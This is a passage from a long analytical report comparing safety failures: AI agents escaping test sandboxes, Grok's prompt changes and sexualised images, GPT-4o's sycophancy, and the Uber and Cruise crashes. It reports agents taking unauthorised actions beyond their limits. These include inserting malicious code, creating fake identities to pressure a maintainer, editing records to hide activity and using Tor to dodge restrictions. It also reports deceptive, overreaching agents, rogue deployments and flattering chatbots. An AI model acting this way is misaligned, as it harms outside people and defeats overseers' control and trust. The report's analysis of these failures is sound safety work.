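Nobody has fully explained why the models had that access. Irregular calls it unintentional, but also argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the connection was there for realism and that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on how to run such tests (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). Anthropic was telling its models that they were offline. When several customers misunderstand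 a setup, the contractor probably has no reliable way of explaining it, whereas a single misunderstanding might be due to the customer's carelessness. Irregular now plans to document the setup of each test with its customers.

The short deadlines fit the shared-pressure explanation. Two or three days leave little time to check a complicated environment, although Irregular does not say that haste caused the mistake.

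### Why the developers also failed

Irregular says the breaches were hard to spot. They occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after the model had taken hundreds of steps. Ordinary security monitors were little help because the models were supposed to be hacking, so nearly everything they did looked suspicious.

This explains why people missed the attacks, which were rare, but it doesn't explain well why they missed the open connection, which was presumably there throughout every affected test. A simple check before the first run would have found it. A developer that waited for something to go wrong would have been much less likely to notice. If a breach occurs once in 10,000 runs, a test of 5,000 runs has about a 39 per cent chance of containing at least one, and somebody would still have to recognise it.

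The developers had strong reasons to make this check, because they supplied powerful models with safeguards switched off and knew more than Irregular did about what those models could do. If one of them had found the connection and complained, Irregular would probably have closed it for the others as well. The connection stayed open from April or earlier until July, which suggests that none of the four made an effective check, although each could have done so regardless of Irregular's mistakes.

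For this reason, the missing checks are better evidence of an industry-wide problem than the breaches are. The four failures are still not fully independent, because every firm may have trusted the same respected specialist or assumed that another customer had already checked. But a developer that uses a different contractor can still learn from them, and should ask whether its own staff have tested the connection or have only read the contractor's description of it.

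The firms have described this responsibility differently. Meta attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular. Google's security chief, Heather Adkins, said her team had worked with its partner "on the changes they've now made to their testing processes". Anthropic also described a misunderstanding with Irregular, but said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Anthropic's approach is safer because a firm that blames its contractor may fix only its relationship with that contractor.

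The incidents had little to do with how hard it is to contain a model during a test. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that keeping models off the internet during a test is a matter of "basic control measures" (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026). Matt Fredrikson, who runs the rival testing firm Gray Swan, was more sympathetic and suggested that testers may need new best practices. Irregular accepts that better use of existing safeguards could have prevented most incidents of this kind, but warns that this may not hold for stronger models. According to Semafor's source, it has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests and does not plan to restore it until it has a new way to contain them.

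### A test with no product to sell

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. It has no shareholders and no model to release, so its failures help test the claim that greed causes these incidents.

In July AISI compared two simulated networks. In each, an agent had to break in and find a target, such as a protected piece of data. AISI did 122 runs with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous hacking. In 10 of the runs, between July 25 and July 28, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

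In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code. Another agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. OpenAI's agents had done something similar with their message board. AISI found no real-world harm from any of this.

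On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, and AISI announced the incident on August 4. It reacted much faster than OpenAI or Anthropic had, partly through luck. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosts the project, and AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test itself. An agent that avoided Tor might have continued for longer.

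Nothing in AISI's explanation of its own mistakes looks like greed. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because that instruction had not clearly been needed before. Yet AISI knew how to limit the risk, since it already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations. This resembles the normalisation of deviance, except that open access was AISI's standard practice for such tests rather than a departure from it.

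AISI also had some warning, because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21, four days before the first of AISI's agents misbehaved. AISI's staff could reasonably have thought that an escape from a closed sandbox had little relevance to a test that was open by design. That reasoning would have been distancing through differencing, but AISI has not said whether anyone there considered the attack's relevance.

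The case shows that an organisation can run a dangerous test without wanting to make money from it. Greed may still have played a part, because commercial developers trained the models. One could argue that Anthropic's commercial choices made Mythos 5 reckless and that AISI only uncovered the result. Public bodies also face pressure, as the *Challenger* case showed.

### Why open access weakens the comparison

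Anthropic failed to check its belief that its models were offline, whereas AISI knew that its models were online but underestimated what they would do there. The AISI test is therefore not another example of an organisation failing to seal a sandbox, and we cannot use it to estimate how often a careful public body would make that mistake.

AISI also had a good reason to allow internet access. Real attackers use the internet, so a test without it could make a model look safer than it is. Irregular's defence of controlled access rests on the same wish for realism. A tester who wants to protect the public therefore has a motive to loosen the restrictions on a model, as does a company in a hurry.

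The numbers are even harder to compare. Nine of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21 per cent) involved an unauthorised action, while Irregular's figure was fewer than one in 10,000. AISI's agents did not have to find an unexpected way online. Some had faulty instructions that made the task appear impossible within the rules, although others took unauthorised actions even when they had everything they needed. The runs were also not independent, because some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind. AISI's 19 unauthorised actions included failed attempts, whereas Irregular counted incidents.

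### What METR found at four developers

METR, the research organisation that later studied OpenAI's agents, had already looked for problems common to the largest developers. Its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information. METR wrote the report before the summer's disclosures, so hindsight could not have influenced its conclusions.

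METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Overreaching included breaking out of sandboxes and using security flaws to get online. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent did anything extreme to gain long-term power.

This is stronger evidence of a common cause than the Irregular incidents, because it does not depend on one contractor. It also matches what happened in the summer, when many of the agents that attacked outside systems had been stuck on their assigned tasks. All current frontier developers use reinforcement learning that rewards finishing a task, so a shared training method is a plausible explanation. But in its summary, METR gives one verdict for the group and does not rank the firms, so a better-run developer might still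 have had better-behaved agents. Some of METR's evidence also came from incidents the companies chose to share.

METR also considered whether agents could start what it calls a rogue deployment, a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but that they could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

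Staff had started the runs that led to the summer's breaches, so these were not rogue deployments in this sense. But they do show that a company can miss a breach unless it is "actively investigating". Anthropic and Irregular already had the evidence in their records, but found the breaches only once they searched for them. METR found that the companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. Even a good system is of limited use if a firm leaves its evaluations out of it, as Anthropic largely did.

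### Tens of thousands of episodes

On September 26, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of model behaviour that an outside evaluator would consider problematic. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, attributes the figure to unnamed sources, who said the total could grow much larger. The episodes include models escaping sandboxes, hijacking websites and trying to avoid monitors.

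The figure includes both successful and failed attempts. Some took place in tests that resembled red-teaming, in which a company tries to make a model misbehave so that it can find weaknesses before others do. Most are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

The rate of episodes also depends on the number of runs. Mills reports that companies make hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more. If each episode came from a different run, 30,000 episodes would mean a rate of 10 per cent in 300,000 runs but 1 per cent in three million. The kind of test matters too. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 per cent of runs in one set of tests, but Anthropic had designed those tasks to be solvable only by escaping. Ten thousand such runs would add about 150 episodes to the total but would be little evidence of how often the model tries to escape during ordinary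 work.

People also disagree on what counts as one episode. AISI's test produced 19 actions in 10 runs, and AISI says most came from a single sustained line of activity by one agent. Depending on the counting rule, the total could be 19, 10 or one. Public tallies have the same problem. The co-founder of Mitiga, a security company, wrote in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the four largest developers had disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October, but that he had counted over 80.

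On October 16 the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two US security agencies published guidance that could make such totals more useful by separating control incidents from near-misses. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a control incident requires an agent to take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's rules or safeguards. A near-miss stops short of this but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Many failed attempts in the Axios total would be near-misses at most. The guidance also treats an action as instructed if an attacker used hidden commands to trick the agent into it, so some of the red-teaming would not count either. The guidance is voluntary, and developers could still interpret "significant" differently.

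Even a rough total suggests that the public knows about only a small part of the incidents the companies have found. It doesn't show that misbehaviour is becoming more common, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both searching much harder in September than in the spring. The Axios figure covers only those two firms, so it can't show whether Google and Meta have fewer such episodes.

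## Grok at xAI and the sycophantic GPT-4o update

The 2026 breaches happened while developers were training or testing their models, but two earlier failures involved chatbots that the public was already using. In 2025 and early 2026 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages and produced sexualised images of real people. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage bad decisions. Much of the evidence links Grok's failures to Musk's own choices, while researchers have since found a tendency to flatter in models from many developers.

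### Two changes to Grok's instructions

xAI released Grok in November 2023. Users of X, Musk's social network, can tag Grok in a post and get a public reply. Its answers depend partly on a *system prompt*, a set of written instructions that the model receives along with each user's message. Changing these instructions changes the chatbot's behaviour without any new training.

In February 2025 users found a line in Grok's prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. Babuschkin told users that Musk was not involved and, according to Fortune (2025), that the system was working as it should because anyone could read the prompt. But users found the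 line only after it went live. If one new employee can rewrite a product's instructions, the company has a problem with its review process, regardless of where that employee worked before.

On May 14 Grok began answering questions about baseball and business software with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that Musk had promoted and that courts and experts reject. In a statement reprinted by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had got around its review process and made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. The company promised to publish its prompts, add checks on changes and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. It did not name the person responsible or explain how they had avoided review. Some people suspected Musk, but no public evidence shows that he made or ordered the change.

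### July 2025: the antisemitic posts

Musk's part in the lead-up to the July episode is easier to document because he posted about it. In June he complained that Grok was parroting the established media and asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI added an instruction for Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler, suggested that people with Jewish surnames were behind anti-white activism, and called itself "MechaHitler".

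xAI attributed the posts to something else. Its apology, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, traced them to a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, which had accidentally brought back some old instructions. Staff ran experiments to find out which lines were responsible. One told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third to keep its replies engaging. When a thread already contained hateful posts, Grok imitated them.

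This account fits the timing well, because the worst posts appeared within hours of the update, while the new line about political incorrectness was already a few days old. Still, NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that xAI removed that line on July 8. The old instructions also prescribed much the same style as the new line. The update may have been an accident, but it brought back a style close to the one Musk had been publicly demanding for weeks.

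Task difficulty is a partly convincing explanation, because nobody can reliably predict how a model will respond to a new sentence in its prompt. But xAI could have tested the combined instructions on a few hundred provocative posts before using them in public. The measures it had promised in May also did not work well. xAI says it noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8, but the update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m., so at least three hours seem to have passed before anyone switched Grok off.

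### The sexualised images

In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tools into X, so anyone with an account could tag Grok under a photograph of a real person and ask it to change the person's clothes. By the end of the month users were doing this to photographs of women who had not consented, and in some cases to photographs of children.

AI Forensics, a European non-profit, examined more than 20,000 images that Grok generated between December 25 and January 1. Gold reports in *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'* that 53 per cent of the images of people showed them in underwear, bikinis or similar clothing. About 2 per cent showed people who looked 18 or younger. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from December 29, or roughly three a second, and that 23,000 of them appeared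 to show children.

xAI had a written rule against this. Its acceptable use policy prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and any sexualisation of children. But a policy addressed to users does little if the product carries out the requests that it forbids.

The fullest account of how the company reached this point is a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*. It drew on documents and on interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. Several of the findings concern decisions by Musk or other managers:

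- From spring 2025 Musk promoted a measure called "user active seconds", the time that people spent talking to Grok.
- xAI at first told several teams to skip sexual material when labelling data, so that Grok would not learn to produce it. By the summer it had dropped this precaution.
- For most of 2025 the team responsible for preventing major harms had two or three people. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens in similar teams.
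- Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal sexual images of children and celebrities.

Signs of trouble appeared long before December. Since the spring, one worker on the image generator had seen users ask Grok to undress people, and estimated that it complied about 90 per cent of the time. In June a post complaining about such edits got more than 27 million views. X's safety staff also had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact, an organisational failure that could occur under any chief executive.

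Gold's sources also told CNN that Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring", and that he complained about restrictions on the image generator at a meeting shortly before the scandal. Three senior safety staff announced their departures around that time. According to The Decoder, one former employee told The Verge that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. Most of these sources are anonymous, some may have spoken to several outlets, and people who leave a company often have grievances. But the Post also obtained a waiver that asked staff to agree to work with sexual material, and source code instructing one of Grok's companion characters to be jealous and sexually forward. Musk himself argued in a public post in August that explicit content had helped earlier technologies such as VHS to succeed.

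Musk said that he was not aware of any naked images of minors, that Grok was supposed to refuse illegal requests, and that the company fixed any failures immediately. xAI answered CNN's questions with an automatic message accusing the media of lying. It first limited image generation to paying users. On January 14 it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into bikinis and other revealing clothing. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that the change applied to everyone on X. The Post found that users in the United States could still make such images in the separate Grok app. But xAI had restricted Grok on X within about three weeks of the surge, which suggests that it could have done so before launch.

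By the time of the Post's article, California's attorney general, the British communications regulator Ofcom, the European Commission and Malaysia had opened investigations, and India had ordered a review of Grok. The regulators alleged breaches of laws on intimate images and child sexual abuse material, but opening an investigation doesn't establish that a company broke the law.

### Why rivals did not do the same

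OpenAI and Google also have models that can edit photographs. If competition for users were enough to cause this failure, both companies should have had a similar one, especially Google, which also had to catch up with ChatGPT.

David Thiel, the former chief technology officer of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told the Post that Grok was "completely unlike" other image-editing services. The biggest developers had typically put strict limits on pictures of real people. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told CNN that software can check an image for children and make the model behave more cautiously, but that these checks slow the product down, use more computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. A manager therefore has to decide whether the checks are worth these drawbacks, and the person with the most authority over that decision at xAI seems to have opposed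 them.

This case supports the leadership explanation more strongly than any other so far. Other firms had the technology and faced similar pressure, but their managers chose differently. Greed is only part of the explanation. Musk wanted more users, and daily downloads of Grok rose by 72 per cent in the first 19 days of January compared with the same days in December. But he also objected to content restrictions on principle, and a leader with such convictions might accept the same risk without expecting to profit from it.

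Gold notes that researchers had also found videos made with a rival product, OpenAI's Sora app, that appeared to show minors in sexualised clothing. Grok's images were unusually visible because it posted them in public replies, whereas outsiders can count few of the images people make in private chats. The evidence that Grok was far worse therefore rests on expert judgement and known differences in design, not on direct measurement of each company's product.

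### What OpenAI changed in GPT-4o

*Sycophancy* means flattering users or agreeing with them excessively. It can be harmless, as when a chatbot calls a dull poem brilliant, but a sycophantic chatbot can also encourage someone to stop taking medication or act on a delusion.

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that the model was behaving badly. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

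OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on May 2. It explains that reinforcement learning for a chatbot combines several reward signals, which might measure whether an answer is correct, safe, helpful or popular. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

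An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while user feedback scores the honest answer at 0.5 and the flattering one at 0.9. If the main signal has 70 per cent of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, at 0.71 to 0.69. At 60 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68. A modest change in the weights can therefore make training favour the flattering answer, even if nobody intended to reward flattery.

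### The decision to release it

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations and gave the model to a small number of users in an *A/B test*, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. Both gave good results. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI considered holding the update back in response, but released it because users in the A/B test had liked it.

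The rule that failed at OpenAI was, in effect, to release an update with good test results unless someone could identify a specific, measurable defect. NASA had similarly demanded measurable evidence of a problem from the engineer Roger Boisjoly before *Challenger* launched.

The rule was especially weak here because the test results and the error came partly from the same source, user approval. OpenAI had trained the model to earn that approval and then used it to measure the result. If people like flattery, the training will make the model more flattering and its test scores will rise. The testers' unease was valuable because it did not depend on user ratings.

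Experts who examine every new model will often feel that something is off, and a company that stopped for each of these doubts might never release anything. OpenAI does not say how many good updates had prompted similar comments. But it could have responded to its testers' vague doubts with a more specific test. OpenAI already had written guidance that its models should not be sycophantic, its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and it was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. None of this had led it to add a test for sycophancy to its release process.

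Difficulty therefore better explains why OpenAI trained a flaw into the model than why nobody caught it. Production pressure may have played a part, but OpenAI doesn't mention a deadline or a competitor in either of its explanations. Nothing in them suggests that executives knew the model would encourage harmful behaviour. They judged weak evidence poorly, reversed the decision within days, and admitted in some detail that they had been warned.

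OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is an expert's impression and the A/B test looks good. The promise concerned product launches, and thirteen months later, when on-call staff noticed strange activity in the ExploitGym evaluation, OpenAI still had no clear rule for stopping research work over such activity.

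### Sycophancy at other developers

If the update had been a mistake specific to OpenAI, other companies' models should not flatter people much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026): four proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven models from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral that anyone can download. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the study provides little evidence about current ones.

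The researchers gave the models three kinds of text and used another AI model to judge whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. The second kind was posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers used only posts where readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong.

| Material | Number of texts | Endorsement by people | Average endorsement by models |
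|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | 48% higher than people |
| Reddit disputes with the author in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful or dishonest acts | 6,560 | No figure given | 47% |

One statement in the last group came from someone thinking of copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

The first row could mean that models endorsed about 58 per cent of actions, which is 48 per cent more than 39, or about 87 per cent, which is 48 percentage points more. The labels on the paper's chart, which give each model's difference from the human rate, support the higher figure. The human rate in the second row is zero because of how the researchers chose the posts, not because every reader blamed the author. The rates also exclude replies that took no explicit side. For a typical model, only about 29 per cent of replies to the general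 questions and about 22 per cent of replies to the harmful statements took one. The models therefore approved of nearly half of the harmful acts on which they took a clear position, not nearly half of all the harmful acts put to them.

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. After eight exchanges, those who used the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right than the others did, and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when participants imagined themselves in somebody else's dispute. It made no significant difference whether participants believed the advice came from a person or an AI. The experiments measured what people said they intended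 to do straight after a single conversation, so they do not show how long the effect lasts.

Participants also preferred the chatbot that flattered them, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. An earlier version of the work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), found that flattery raised rated quality by 9 per cent in both its experiments. OpenAI's A/B test had shown the same preference. Whatever its leaders want, any developer that trains on users' ratings or judges a model by them will face it too.

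### Two rivals test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models with their own internal evaluations. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) reports Anthropic's half, which compared four OpenAI models with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. An AI agent played users in unusual situations, and a Claude model scored the conversations, with the identity of the tested model nearly always hidden from it. The scores for each kind of behaviour came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns.

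All six models showed some sycophancy. In the worst cases they encouraged simulated users who appeared to be delusional. A model would usually begin by suggesting that the user seek help, then become more supportive after the user ignored the advice for a few turns. This was especially common in Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. OpenAI's o3 did best overall, but even it supported a simulated cancer patient who believed their doctor was poisoning them.

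Anthropic evaluated a competitor's models with a judge it had built itself, so its ranking deserves some suspicion. Its criticism of its own flagship model is more believable. Bowman and colleagues warn that the absolute scores mean little because they depend on which scenarios the agent tried. The comparison excluded the extra instructions and filters in ChatGPT, and it took place after OpenAI had withdrawn the April update. The other half of the exercise, published by OpenAI (2025), covered four different subjects and did not measure sycophancy, so the two companies did not check each other's results on this point.

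GPT-4.1 and o3 differed even though they came from the same company under the same leaders, so much of the variation must come from how a firm trains each model. OpenAI claimed that GPT-5, released that August, was substantially less sycophantic, and Anthropic reported moderate progress with Claude Opus 4.1. If those claims are right, the tendency is common but firms can reduce it.

### What evidence would change these conclusions

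The image scandal was probably mostly specific to xAI, because Musk opposed restrictions that his rivals had adopted. It is less clear that the July posts were. Musk said that Grok had been "too eager to please", and xAI had instructed it to be engaging and match the user's tone, so part of that failure was a kind of sycophancy. Nobody outside xAI knows enough about the May episode to blame the company's leaders for it.

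Researchers could test the conclusion about the images by giving Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, in the versions the public had in January 2026, the same requests to edit pictures of consenting adults. If the models complied about equally often, Grok's connection to X would explain the scandal better than Musk's views. Internal records could also weaken the conclusion, for instance if they showed that staff had assured Musk that the safeguards worked. The failure may also spread to other developers. David Evan Harris, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, told the Post that companies were already loosening their limits on realistic images of people to show that they were growing. If other developers end up with the same problem, that would suggest xAI was the first firm to give in to a shared pressure rather than an exception.

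Training on human approval is a plausible common cause of mild sycophancy at many firms. GPT-4o suddenly became much more sycophantic with the April update because OpenAI added a new training signal and overruled its testers. A competitor could be right to blame that update on OpenAI and still have a sycophantic model of its own.

The evidence for that common cause is mostly indirect. Cheng and colleagues showed that sycophancy was widespread, but not that any particular training method caused it, and OpenAI called its own diagnosis an early assessment. A better test would be to train two copies of one model, one with rewards based on users' approval and one without, and compare how often each took the user's side in the same Reddit disputes. If the rates were equal, the cause would more likely be the model's initial training text or some other part of its training.

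## Self-driving cars at Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Self-driving cars allow a rough comparison of differently run companies, because several firms attempted the same task on American roads and investigators recorded what went wrong. No one has made the more direct test of giving two such companies the same AI model and comparing their accidents. Uber, the ride-hailing company, set up its Advanced Technologies Group in 2015 to build a self-driving car. General Motors owned most of Cruise, which was founded in 2013. Waymo, now a sister company of Google, began as a Google project in 2009.

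### How Uber's software handled the pedestrian

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that looks for the causes of accidents and does not assign blame, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

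The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, about 350 feet away. The software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Standing still, or travelling along the next lane |
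| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the software changed its classification of an object, it stopped using its record of where the object had been. So it treated a woman walking across the road as a series of new objects, most of which it took to be stationary.

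The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake violently. After that second, the software's maximum braking could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The software instead sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

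The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. When Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system on, the car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

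Recognising a person with a bicycle at night was technically hard, and the NTSB expected experimental software to make such mistakes, but preparing for them was an organisational task. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its operators to expect people to cross away from crosswalks, but its software could not account for the possibility that a pedestrian might intend to do so.

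By December 2018 Uber had changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking commands should take priority. Both systems could then run together, so Uber took at most nine months to solve the conflict that had led it to give up a working safeguard.

### One operator, and nobody checking

Until autumn 2017, each Uber test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, with a tablet to make the recording easier. It told the NTSB that the change allowed it to run more test cars.

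On the night of the crash, the operator was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the impact. A second person in the car might also have told the operator to put the phone away.

A camera filmed the operator, but Uber rarely checked such recordings. Its checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, and it dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. People who supervise a machine that rarely fails tend to stop paying attention, which researchers call automation complacency. Uber therefore needed more checks after it removed the second person.

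Uber's self-driving group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and a lack of measures against their complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all three to Uber's "inadequate safety culture". It also cited the pedestrian's drug-impaired decision to cross at that spot and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

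The NTSB inferred a poor culture largely from the missing safeguards, so the culture can't explain why they were missing. Uber's reason for removing the second operator is more informative, but it fits both the leadership explanation and the shared-pressure explanation.

### Cruise: the accident and the briefings

By 2023 Cruise was running a driverless taxi service in San Francisco. On the night of October 2, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing against the light and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at about 19 miles per hour, stopped briefly, then drove another 20 feet with her trapped underneath. She was critically injured.

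General Motors and Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate how Cruise had dealt with regulators after the crash. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a California regulator, along with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but would have noticed the impact and kept the car still.

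Just before the impact, the sensors that the collision software relied on could detect only the woman's raised leg. The software wrongly placed her beside the car and registered a side collision. Cruise had programmed the car to pull over after a side collision instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but because of a labelling error in its map, the software did not treat that position as a place to stop.

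Cruise's staff learned about the dragging overnight. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer posted to the company's emergency channel that the car had moved with the woman underneath. According to Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 employees knew this before Cruise briefed officials later that day, and some of them gave the briefings.

Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the whole accident and answer questions. Its staff did not mention that the car had dragged a pedestrian when they briefed the mayor's office, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. In all three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly.

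Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours but took ten days to send it to the DMV. Its first two written reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on October 24.

Cruise's executives had a legitimate complaint, because journalists initially blamed their car and did not mention the Nissan. To try to correct this, the executives showed journalists a video that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman, and they kept showing it after they knew about the dragging.

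Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It did not find that employees had intended to deceive anyone. Cruise had given NHTSA the full video and discussed the dragging with San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments, which makes it less likely that employees meant to hide it from the DMV. However, there was some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV failed to notice the dragging.

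Quinn Emanuel's finding about intent deserves some caution, because the firm was working for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators. Its criticism of its own clients is easier to trust. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise accepted the conclusions and disclosed that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating. Much of Cruise's senior management had already left in December.

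The difficulty of autonomous driving contributed a great deal to the accident, but it does not explain the failure to tell a regulator that the car had dragged someone, since disclosure required no new technology. The leadership explanation fits the response better than the accident, as with Google's and Meta's slow disclosures in 2026.

### Would Uber's crash have predicted Cruise's?

Someone who had studied Uber's crash in Tempe could have predicted part of the later technical failure at Cruise. In both cases the software misjudged a person in an unusual position and then followed a rule meant for a different situation. After the Tempe crash, a regulator could reasonably have asked every developer what its car would do if the software was wrong about what was in front of it. That question applied to Cruise, although asking it might not have uncovered the error in how the car located an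 impact.

The lesson about inattentive operators did not apply to Cruise, because its taxis had no operators. Cruise also had a safety management system and a written plan for serious incidents, which assigned roles and described what to do at each stage. A regulator looking for Uber's organisational gaps might have found this reassuring. But at least one employee told Quinn Emanuel that staff abandoned the plan that night because it required too much manual work.

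Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after its crash and gave the NTSB comprehensive data from the trip. Cruise left out the most important fact when it described its own accident to regulators, and Uber's response had given little reason to expect this.

### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers

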